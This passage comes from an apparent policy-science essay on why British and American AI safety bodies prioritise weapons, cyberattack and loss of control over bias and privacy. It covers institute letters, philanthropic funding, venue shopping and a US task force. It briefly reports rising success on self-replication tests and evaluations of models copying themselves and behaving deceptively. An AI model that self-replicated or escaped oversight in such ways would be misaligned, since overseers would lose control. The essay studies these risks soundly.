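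Both harms got official attention, mainly from legislators, courts and online-safety regulators, so focusing events alone cannot explain why an institute lists one harm and not another. DeLeo and colleagues allow for this, since they say an event's effect depends partly on the powers and agencies already in place. But this makes the theory less useful here, because the existing agencies then explain most of the list.

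The British institute's societal resilience team is a partial exception, because reports of self-harm among young chatbot users helped to prompt its creation.

### Can a test result stand in for a disaster?

An AI safety institute can publish evidence that a disaster is coming, as the British institute's directors did on 29 November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told the prime minister that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, though they added that they were "highly uncertain". They were most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. They wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that nobody had reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more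 capable systems.

Some of the letter's evidence was about how much AI companies use their own systems, so it was not strictly a test report. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors cited an OpenAI estimate, which valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what the company paid its researchers, not counting shares. The institute could not have measured this itself.

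Burnham acted on the letter at once, announcing a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He also promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its four principles were human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Many reporters covered the warning, including Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

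The dates make it unlikely that the letter caused any of this. Burnham had discussed the dangers with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. He then asked the AI Security Institute to publish it on the afternoon he appeared before the committee. The government's website carried his response at 3.14 p.m. and the letter ten minutes later. The letter did no harm and surprised none of the officials concerned. In Birkland's terms it was a planned event, like a rally, but organised by the government.

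Earlier publications are a better test of whether evidence can draw attention on its own. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a version of the Anthropic model mentioned above, was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated cyberattacks. In May ARI (2026) wrote to the White House about reviewing models before release. By early August, according to Coleman (2026) in *Coleman's AI Policy Update*, the White House had made its informal review of new models more formal, and had done so before the break-in became public. But Mythos had also become a news story in its own right, and someone had gained unauthorised access to it, so nobody can separate the effect of the British tests from the effect of those events.

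Published test results are more like Kingdon's indicators than like disasters. A series of them can show a trend, as the unemployment rate does, and officials who already want to act can use the latest figure. The sharp rise in success rates on the institute's self-replication tests was at least as alarming as the letter, but the government did not set up a Cabinet committee afterwards.

A government that can choose when to release a warning can misuse it. The Prime Minister's Office said in the same announcement that the Budget had put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. An institute that gets more money when ministers are alarmed has some reason to alarm them. The directors openly admitted uncertainty, which is evidence against bad faith. The best protection would be to publish results on a fixed timetable, as statistical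 offices do, so that neither the institute nor the prime minister could choose when to release them.

### From Bletchley to Manchester

The international AI summits give a rough record of how much attention leaders paid to catastrophic risk. Britain called the Bletchley meeting of November 2023 an AI Safety Summit, and its declaration focused on misuse and loss of control. In Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave safety a minor place. India called its February 2026 meeting in Delhi the AI Impact Summit, reflecting its interest in AI for development. By the end of 2026, Burnham was promising to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency.

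Attention to catastrophe therefore fell for more than two years and then returned. But the record has weaknesses. Each host chooses its own theme, so the Paris and Delhi summits partly reflect what France and India wanted. The G20 is a separate series of meetings with its own members. Britain's institute also kept working on loss of control while summits hardly discussed it.

Downs's cycle describes public attention, but internet searches suggest that the public hardly noticed the first wave. Ministers became alarmed and then lost interest, though their reasons may resemble the ones Downs gave. By 2025 the drawbacks of caution were clearer, since governments wanted investment from the companies they might have had to restrain. But Britain and the United States had also changed governments, and no disaster had occurred. Any one of these would have been enough to close Kingdon's window, so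 it is impossible to tell from the timing of the decline which one did.

The return is just as hard to attribute. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the importance of AI as an issue had grown since he became prime minister in July 2026, but the focusing event, the break-in at Hugging Face, happened that same month. The British and American governments learned of the break-in at the same time, but only Britain had a new leader, and attention rose more there. This suggests that who was in office mattered more than the event, though two countries are a very small sample.

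### Did events only confirm the list?

Before July 2026, some AI security experts thought that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make policymakers act, as Fortune reported. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted, and many people believe this ended the growth of American nuclear power. Birkland disputes this, citing Baumgartner and Jones, who found that nuclear power had already lost its political protection by 1974. The accident did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed nobody, so the industry could present it as proof that its back-up systems worked.

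Birkland makes a similar point about September 11. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks, long before the official inquiry into the attacks finished, and conservatives had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. In his view, events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but they do not create new policy by themselves.

A sceptic could apply this to AI and hold that the events of 2026 only confirmed priorities that governments had already set. The order of dates can test this claim:

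| What the event did | Before it | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the list | The risk is absent | The risk appears within months |
| Speeded things up | The risk is on the list, but decisions are slow | Decisions bunch together |
| Only confirmed the list | The risk is on the list | Decisions continue at their old pace |

Loss of control was already on government agendas before the break-in at Hugging Face. The British institute and the EU Code had both included it by 2025. Even in the United States, a proposed federal framework covered loss of control, cyberattack and weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented on the framework in June and objected that nobody had agreed on how to measure any of these risks.

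The remedies had also been proposed before the event. In its May letter, ARI had urged the White House to include security incident reporting in any pre-release review of models. In July, Casar demanded mandatory disclosure of incidents, and in November, Burnham included quick reporting among his principles. A draft bill that would require the leading AI companies to disclose risks was already circulating in Congress when OpenAI admitted the break-in.

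The pace did change, as did the rank of the people involved. Lawmakers produced a bill and several formal demands within two weeks of the first disclosure. In Britain, loss of control moved from a specialist institute to a committee that the prime minister chairs. The dates fit the middle row of the table best, at least for Congress. For Britain, they fit it only if Burnham would have acted more slowly without the break-in, which is impossible to know because his arrival in office could also explain the timing.

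Biological attack joined the list without any event. Britain funded its AI Biosecurity Lab before anyone had carried out an attack with AI's help. The American mandate would be the clearest place to look for an event's effect on the list, because the mandate still omits loss of control. If officials add it in the coming months, the break-in will be the obvious explanation, but the framework under discussion in June would explain the change equally well.

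## Policy entrepreneurs

Loss of control was on the agenda at Bletchley almost three years before the break-in at Hugging Face, so something other than a disaster must have put it there. Kingdon would have looked for policy entrepreneurs, people who press an idea on officials before the officials show much interest. Much like business entrepreneurs, they are defined by investing time, energy, reputation and sometimes money "in the hope of a future return", according to a definition quoted in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (Mintrom, 2019).

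Kingdon found policy entrepreneurs in many jobs, inside and outside government, but thought they differed from the typical politician, official or interest-group leader. An entrepreneur has already picked a remedy and stakes something on getting it adopted. A lobbyist usually argues for whatever a client needs that year, which is often no change at all. An expert answers the questions officials ask and loses little if they ignore the answers. An official mostly carries out policies that someone else chose. Yoshua Bengio acted as an expert when he led an international review of the evidence on AI risk, and as something closer to an entrepreneur when he signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development.

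### What entrepreneurs do

Much of a policy entrepreneur's work is describing a problem so that other people see their own interests in it. Ken Livingstone, a former mayor of London, presented climate change as a matter for cities as well as nations, which gave other mayors a reason to join the C40 group he promoted. Entrepreneurs also look for evidence that a crisis is near or that current policy has failed. i2Insights' *A primer on policy entrepreneurs* (2017) adds that their arguments often break up old alignments of interests.

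Policy entrepreneurs also keep a solution ready. Thomas Kalil, an adviser in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, recommended a growing "toolbox" of policies to match to whatever problem came up. A working example helps more than a proposal, because politicians fear backing something that fails. American foundations have therefore paid for pilot projects in health insurance and school vouchers before asking legislators to expand them.

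Policy entrepreneurs also need allies. Robert Klein, a Californian property developer whose son had diabetes, wanted public money for stem cell research. He persuaded existing groups to work together instead of starting his own. Universities that stood to gain helped draft the ballot measure, which went to the state's voters in 2004. Mintrom and Sandra Vergari had earlier found that entrepreneurs get ideas from contacts in other places and get them adopted through contacts in their own government.

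After that, entrepreneurs wait for a policy window, and many never get one. Most case studies follow entrepreneurs who succeeded, which makes these methods look more reliable than they are.

### Britain in 2023

The British government's white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators and mentioned risks to privacy, human rights and physical safety. By late May, Punching Up's *The AI white paper explained* (2023) was already calling it out of date.

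Ian Hogarth, who invested in AI start-ups and co-wrote an annual report on the field, had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he warned that God-like AI "could be a force beyond our control or understanding", and urged companies to spend more on alignment research and accept some government oversight. Today in the Markets reports that he also wanted legislators to question the heads of AI laboratories under oath. He wanted governments to research artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at most intellectual work, through a joint agency modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN.

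The essay appeared in the same few months as three events that, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, produced major news cycles: the pause letter, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google, and the one-sentence statement on extinction. The Future of Life Institute organised the letter and the Center for AI Safety the statement. When Sunak announced his summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023).

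On 18 June the government made Hogarth chair of its taskforce, reporting to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised him the same freedom to act quickly as the vaccine taskforce. The taskforce and its £100 million existed before his appointment. He got a team that tested models with the companies' consent, rather than the CERN he had wanted.

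ARC Evals, a non-profit organisation, had already put that remedy into practice by testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. It became one of the taskforce's first partners, along with Redwood Research, the think tank RAND and the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement. The Center therefore helped to prepare the summit at which governments responded to its statement.

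Hogarth's first progress report for the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explains why outsiders mattered so much. When he arrived in June, the department had one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, a doctoral student who had paused his studies. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of such experience. Some members came from companies such as Microsoft and DeepMind, and others from AI safety research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Redwood Research. In 2023, a government that wanted to test models for dangerous abilities had few other places to recruit.

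Some of the Frontier AI Taskforce's early recruits had a broader focus. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, which aims to steer technology towards the common good, joined on loan to develop "social evaluations". By the end of October the taskforce had also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in testing models for social harms. But when Hogarth summarised the taskforce's eleven partnerships in the second progress report, the fields he named were biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that Sunak was pressing other countries that month to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm".

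### Money and careers

Many of these organisations have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members have concluded that preventing human extinction, including extinction by AI, deserves a large share of that money and time. The spiked polemic *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) summed up the critics' view as "The weirdos have captured Westminster."

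Campos and Schiff give a more careful history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 to speed up advanced AI, and turned to its dangers in 2005. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford developed similar ideas. Both were small and depended on a few donors. Larger sums arrived after 2015, above all from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023.

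Campos and Schiff also write that the movement had concentrated on technical research, but its funders rapidly increased their policy grants after the alarm of 2023. The earlier grants may have mattered more to the British institute, because they supported people the government could later hire. Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley centre $5.5 million in 2016 and another $11 million later, and the taskforce hired from the centre in 2023. The foundation did not have to lobby the British government to influence whom it could recruit.

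Some recruits rose quickly. Jade Leung left OpenAI for the taskforce in 2023 and became the institute's chief technology officer, and later also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 she left both full-time posts for personal reasons and took part-time ones, including vice-chair of the institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Recruits like her bring ideas into government more reliably than a letter does, because they are still there after the news coverage ends. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute attracts top technical staff on salaries below those in the private sector, so it probably attracts people who already care about the risks it studies.

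In Washington, donors paid for staff more directly. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023) found people funded by Open Philanthropy in all three offices that the Senate majority leader had asked to look into AI. RAND received more than $15 million from the foundation that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, called the funding for AI policy staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". One anonymous researcher thought that repetition alone was leading officials to take existential risk for granted.

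Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that critics had called the foundation's work on pandemics speculative until COVID-19 arrived, and that its focus on catastrophe did not imply other research was worthless. Nancy Connell, a former researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, described pressure to present issues as catastrophic. The center replied that its work on large biological threats long predated its first grant. Many of the congressional fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said that Horizon was a separate body and denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing the fellows, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*.

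This last reply answers only part of the criticism. A donor can leave every placement to others and still affect what Congress hears, because paying for fellows in AI and biosecurity gives offices free help on those subjects and no others. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who proposed a bill on AI auditors after the break-in at Hugging Face, noticed the effect in 2023. He told Politico that few of the groups that came to see him about catastrophic risks asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. But he also wasn't sure they were right about the danger, and he declined to commit to their proposals.

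### Briefing members of parliament

The campaign group ControlAI has tried a cheaper method in Britain. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through using a chatbot for small tasks. A typical MP has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so a free 45-minute explanation was welcome.

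She found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" invited the question "How so?" Beginning with the 2023 statement and showing its signatories worked better, and some politicians visibly changed their attitude as they read the names. This is the deference that Kuran and Sunstein describe. She also used a minister's speech to lobby other politicians, quoting Peter Kyle's warning in Munich about losing control of AI.

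One in three of the politicians she met publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for rules on the most powerful systems. People had told the group that no politician would sign anything so strong. But the figure covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they risk little by signing. The briefings began a year after Bletchley, so they cannot be the reason the British institute's list includes loss of control. At most, they have made it harder for a minister to remove it.

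### An experiment on legislators

A success rate of one in three does not show what the same politicians would have done without a briefing. Daniel Schiff, who studied the frames in federal documents, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff addressed this problem with an experiment. In late 2021 they worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email, all of which included an invitation to a webinar on AI that December.

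Some emails told a story, such as one about competition with China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control version gave only basic facts about the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied the frame, with some emails stressing economic and geopolitical effects and others social and ethical ones. They counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

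Emails that told a story raised engagement by 30% over the control email, and emails with expert information did about as well. Ethical frames did as well as economic ones among both Republicans and Democrats. Legislators engaged much more if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions, or if their state had not yet passed a law on AI. The latter finding suggests that policy entrepreneurs gain most by making their case early.

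A 30% rise can be small in absolute terms. If 5 in 100 legislators had responded to the control email, 6.5 in 100 would have responded to a story. A click also doesn't necessarily mean agreement, since someone may open a story about facial recognition out of curiosity or to rebut it, and an assistant may be the one who clicks. Stories can also reduce support. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narrative messages can weaken state legislators' support for childcare policies. Emails also compete with stronger influences. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) found that state legislators take their priorities from both constituents and national politicians, and respond most to the politically engaged partisans in their states.

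The result also dates from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and no email in the experiment warned of catastrophe. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, have since studied how AI policy in the United States at first looked bipartisan and then began to divide the parties. If the experiment were repeated today, Republicans and Democrats might click on different emails.

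Even so, the experiment is relevant to why the institutes leave out discrimination. Legislators were as likely to open an email about social harms as one about growth or China, which suggests they were willing to hear from campaigners against biased AI. If those campaigners failed to get their concerns into the institutes, the reason probably lies in what happened after they had legislators' attention.

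### Companies want other things

AI companies have far more money for lobbying than any of these groups, and mostly use it for other purposes. Several of the politicians García Martínez met said technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks. Before the 2026 American midterm elections, technology companies and investors were putting together up to $200 million to unseat politicians they saw as too unfriendly to AI development.

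The two sides can still want the same rule. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies harms to marginalised groups, argued in 2023 that licences for powerful models would suit the few rich firms able to obtain them. Hanson made a related point about effective altruists, many of whom think a few closely watched companies are safer than many and so have little wish to break up the industry. There are also personal and financial ties. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million, and people inside the movement still argue about whether the grant bought influence over safety or sped up the race.

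However, their interests conflict over slowing AI development. Some of the network's members want to halt development of more powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe, but no company that sells such models wants to be the only one forced to stop. Britain's arrangements have so far suited the companies better than the campaigners. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute still cannot compel anyone to share a model, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

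### The capture argument

Critics often call all this capture. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) defines regulatory capture as undue influence by an industry, or another special interest, on the agencies or lawmakers meant to regulate it. The authors apply the term to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The critics of effective altruism mean something else, namely that a network of donors and researchers chose the government's priorities. Their argument needs four claims to be true:

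- The network was organised.
- It had access to the officials who set priorities.
- The government's priorities changed.
- They would not have changed without the network.

The catastrophic-risk network was clearly organised, but so were its rivals. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) traces a run of conferences, open letters and new research centres from 2015 onwards, including the AI Now Institute, which campaigns on present-day harms. AI researchers also helped to write the EU's ethics guidelines, and a European commissioner strongly indicated that the coming AI law would build on them. Campos and Schiff think the AI ethics movement was unusually successful at getting officials' attention. Yet only the catastrophic-risk network got its main concern into the institutes. It had more money to place people in government, which supports the critics, but it also had people who could test the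 newest models, which is a more ordinary reason to hire them.

Its access is equally well documented. Hogarth had to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe, which addressed his financial interests but not his convictions. But other people also had access. Of the seven members of the taskforce's first advisory board, only Bengio and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, worked on AI safety. Three were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The others were a senior doctor and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to run the summit for the prime minister. The security officials would have been interested in biological weapons and hacking without a philanthropist's influence.

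The British government's priorities changed between March and November 2023, though less on some risks than on others. Britain had worked on weapons and cyberattacks for decades, and the taskforce extended that work to a new technology. Loss of control was new to most of the government, and it was still a marginal subject in official US documents in January 2026.

The claim that nothing would have changed otherwise is the hardest to defend. Hinton and Bengio were well known long before the network had money, and Hinton left Google to speak freely. The chief executives of the leading companies also signed the extinction statement. Berger could fairly say that a broad set of experts now recognised these risks. Politicians could also reason about the risks unaided. When Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer heard experts disagree about catastrophe in 2023, he said, "When it's that severe, we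 can't take the risk."

A critic can answer that the experts' concern was less independent than it looks. Campos and Schiff credit the two early institutes with shaping concepts, such as "alignment", that researchers and officials still use, and Bengio joined the taskforce's board. But experts who find an argument convincing have been persuaded, and calling that capture would make every successful idea suspect. The stronger complaint is that other people never got a similar hearing. Raji dismissed a 2023 study of chatbots and bioweapons, by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding, arguing that anyone could find the same information through Google. Models have improved greatly since, and the British institute's later biology tests make the danger look more serious than she allowed. Those tests do not show that the 2023 study was good evidence, or that officials were right to rely on it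 then.

Defenders also point out that the institute outlived the government that created it. After the 2024 election, Labour renamed it but kept most of its research. Andy Burnham praised Leung's work in September 2026, and the following month his government published a plan that allocated £415 million of its £621 million in itemised AI spending to four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If donors had pushed the agenda on Sunak, it might have ended when he left office. But Hogarth was still chair when Labour renamed the institute, and Leung was advising the prime minister, so the new government heard about AI partly from the people whose influence is in question. Downs also observed that agencies usually outlive the alarm that created them.

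The American case is a better test because a new administration brought in different allies. It kept weapons and cyberattack on the centre's list and dropped loss of control. That is roughly what one would expect if security agencies would have supported the first two anyway, while the third depended on particular people having influence in government. It is only one case, and the administration's dislike of regulation could also explain it. For Britain, the most useful evidence would be any list of risks that officials drew up for the taskforce between its announcement in April 2023 and Hogarth's arrival in June.

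## Venue shopping and the division of work between public bodies

State legislators were as likely to open an email about AI's social harms as one about economic growth, yet no AI safety institute has a team for bias or privacy. Campaigners against those harms may have had better places to take their complaints. Suing an employer does not require a laboratory, and equality regulators and courts were dealing with discrimination long before 2023.

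### Choosing where to fight

A venue is an institution with authority to decide on an issue, such as a government department, a congressional committee or a court. Venue shopping means taking an issue to the institution most likely to decide it the way one wants. The idea comes from Baumgartner and Jones, who found, as Cairney (2011) explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, that most problems do not naturally belong to any one institution and that responsibility for them often moves over time. People who keep losing in one venue therefore have a reason to try another.

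American environmental groups used venue shopping in the 1960s. Unhappy with a federal agency's decisions, they appealed to members of Congress who had not previously been involved in the subject. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, which gave the groups better access to the courts and prepared the way for the Environmental Protection Agency.

Campaigners can also appeal to the public, which Baumgartner and Jones treat as a separate strategy. A mass audience needs a broad and simple message, whereas specialists will consider a technical one. When researchers tested messages on American voters, those about extinction ranked last, so people worried about loss of control had good reason to look for venues where voters have little say.

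Campaigners do not always plan such moves. In *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, Pralle (2003) studied Canadian forest campaigners who took their cause abroad. She found that groups often experiment and pick venues partly to suit their own needs and identity. Some move because their understanding of the problem has changed. For example, a researcher who decides that AI companies are in a global race will start to care about summits, even if they have not lost at home. In *The "Mouse That Roared"*, a study of the campaign to get Canadian towns to restrict lawn pesticides, Pralle (2006) argues that moving can also backfire.

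Two other patterns can look like venue shopping. In forum proliferation, the number of bodies that deal with an issue grows, as when the G7, the OECD and the Bletchley summit all took up generative AI in 2023. In an ordinary division of labour, the law gives each part of a problem to the body with the right skills. Calling something venue shopping requires evidence that someone steered an issue to one body because they expected a less favourable decision elsewhere.

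### How a venue changes the problem

Every venue has rules about who may take part. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, argue that clear and restrictive rules let insiders treat anyone else as an "outsider" and dismiss calls for radical change as uninformed or dangerous. The way people think about an issue then supports the venue that handles it. For example, governments that see smoking as a health problem restrict tobacco, while those that see it as an economic matter support the industry.

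Rules of evidence have a similar effect. Cairney notes that American civil rights policy changed a great deal when people no longer had to prove intent to discriminate and could instead use statistics to show that chance could not explain who was selected. A hiring program has no intent, so its decisions could hardly count as discrimination under the older rule, but a rejected applicant with enough data can make a case under the newer one.

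Suppose a chatbot has been talking to a lonely teenager who then self-harms. Different venues would handle the case in different ways:

| Venue | Evidence that counts | People with a say | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Repeated tests of the model | Researchers | Advice to the company, published results |
| Court | This teenager's messages, the company's records | The family, lawyers, expert witnesses | Damages or a settlement |
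| Regulator or attorney general | Complaints, documents that the company must hand over | Investigators, lawyers | Fines, binding promises |
| Legislature | Testimony, letters from voters | Parents, companies, campaigners | Age limits, new legal duties |
| International summit | Expert reports | Diplomats, invited scientists and executives | A declaration, voluntary promises |

If the model gives a dangerous reply in 2 out of 1,000 conversations, the institute's researchers can compare that failure rate with other models'. The court is concerned with one conversation, and the other 999 are at most background. Both views are valid, but a government will think of the problem as a rate if it hears only from the institute, and as a wrong done to a family if it hears only from the court.

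### Where AI harms went

Broadly, governments assigned work on catastrophic risks to new technical institutes and summits, and left present-day harms to existing bodies. The table lists the main bodies. Ofcom is Britain's online-safety regulator, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American agency for consumer protection and competition.

| Harm | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
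| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Security Institute, defence laboratory | NIST's centre, defence and energy departments |
| Cyberattack | AI Security Institute, National Cyber Security Centre | NIST's centre, National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Loss of control | AI Security Institute | Nobody by clear mandate |
| Biased hiring | Equality regulator, employment tribunals | Courts, states, federal employment regulator |
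| Privacy | Data protection regulator | FTC, state attorneys general |
| Chatbots and children | Ofcom for some services, AI Security Institute for research | Courts, state attorneys general, legislatures |
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | Police, Ofcom | Police, FTC |

There is little evidence of venue shopping when Britain set up its AI safety institute. The white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, none of which covered loss of control, so nobody had taken that risk to a regulator and lost. More accurately, the government created a new venue and then staffed it with people who cared about certain risks.

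Venue shopping is easier to find among present-day harms. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, wanted to make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, since the law then punished only those who shared one. She introduced her own bill in 2024, but ministers preferred to put an offence in a crime bill that Parliament had not yet begun to debate. Owen then pressed for it in a data bill already before the Lords, which became law with the offence included in June 2025. Ministers brought the offence into force early in 2026. Owen switched bills within the same Parliament, so this is a mild case of venue shopping, but it got her the offence sooner. The offence applies to whoever makes or requests the image and does not change what any model can produce, which is the part of the problem an institute could have tested.

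In the American example, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including that the app was a defective product. Garcia also testified to a Senate subcommittee that September, and in November Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuit put pressure on one company within about a year, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death, and other families have no verdict to rely on.

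Garcia had few alternatives, because no American regulator approves chatbots before companies release them. State attorneys general have since become more active, and in August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies about harm to children. In May 2025 Congress made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI deepfakes, and told the FTC to ensure that websites remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

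### Keeping AI out of party politics

Legislators can also choose where to put an issue inside a single legislature. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 American states and carried out four case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They wanted to know how a new issue turns into a fight between parties, and identified four possible "partisan triggers":

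- competing definitions of the problem;
- the policy tools that legislators prefer;
- the interests that take part;
- the policy subsystem that handles the issue, meaning the community of specialists and interests around a subject such as insurance or elections.

Steering an issue towards a less controversial subsystem has been called "subsystem shopping". For example, a legislator worried about deepfakes could present a bill as a way to protect children instead of as an election measure. Hardly anyone would want to vote against a child protection bill, while an election bill would make each party suspect the other of trying to silence its candidates.

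This worked at first because AI was not clearly either party's issue. Industries that expected disruption took part, and legislators deferred to non-partisan experts. Agreement then became harder as AI was linked to subjects that voters associate with one party, lobbyists coordinated better, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

The finding may help explain the American centre's list. Americans tend to associate discrimination with the Democrats, so a Republican administration could easily drop bias from the list while keeping weapons and cyberattacks. The theory is less useful for explaining why the administration also dropped loss of control, which neither party owned in 2025.

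This evidence has limits. The 129 legislators surveyed are fewer than 2% of the roughly 7,300 in the country, and those who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The case studies also cover only laws that passed, so they may make cooperation look easier than it was by leaving out bills that died in early party fights.

### A task force without the cybersecurity agency

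A government can also keep a body out of a venue. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps American federal departments, banks, power companies and water utilities defend themselves against hackers. It would be the obvious place to discuss AI-enabled attacks on them, but an industry source described it as "at the table, not in the game". By May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer. It was also not among the agencies that first got access to Anthropic's Mythos.

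CISA still had a formal role that summer. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, named CISA alongside the Treasury and the National Security Agency in its section on the secure deployment of advanced models. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes the three as jointly responsible for setting up classified tests. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that went further and proposed making AI an official critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency.

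On 4 October President Trump announced a different arrangement, a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC, and its other members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) also lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the head of the government's personnel office. On 5 October *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was absent. Four weeks later *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) described CISA as still "conspicuously missing" and reported that experts expected the group to have trouble working with infrastructure operators without it.

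On 12 November the task force discussed the kind of work that CISA does. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that members considered how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats was due to expire the following month.

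The White House's reason for leaving CISA out is uncertain. One anonymous source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the agency reminds him of Chris Krebs, its former director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Another possible reason is that CISA had less to offer after the cuts, and some experts had doubted its effectiveness even before them. But the administration made those cuts itself, so Trump's view of the agency may partly explain its weakness too. Rank does not explain the omission, because the head of the personnel office got a seat.

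Cyberattack stayed near the top of the American agenda while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency responsible for defending against it, lost influence. So a topic can keep its place without its most obvious sponsor, at least when others, such as the National Security Agency, also care about it. But officials may come to view the topic differently, because intelligence officials are practised at looking for foreign attackers, whereas CISA's staff would know whether a small water utility has anyone who can install a security update.

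The task force's report could test this. Members have 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. If their home institutions shape what they see, the report should cover foreign rivals and consumer fraud more than the defences of small utilities. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton will also lead wider discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. That could bring issues such as jobs before an intelligence chief.

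### The case for a narrow institute

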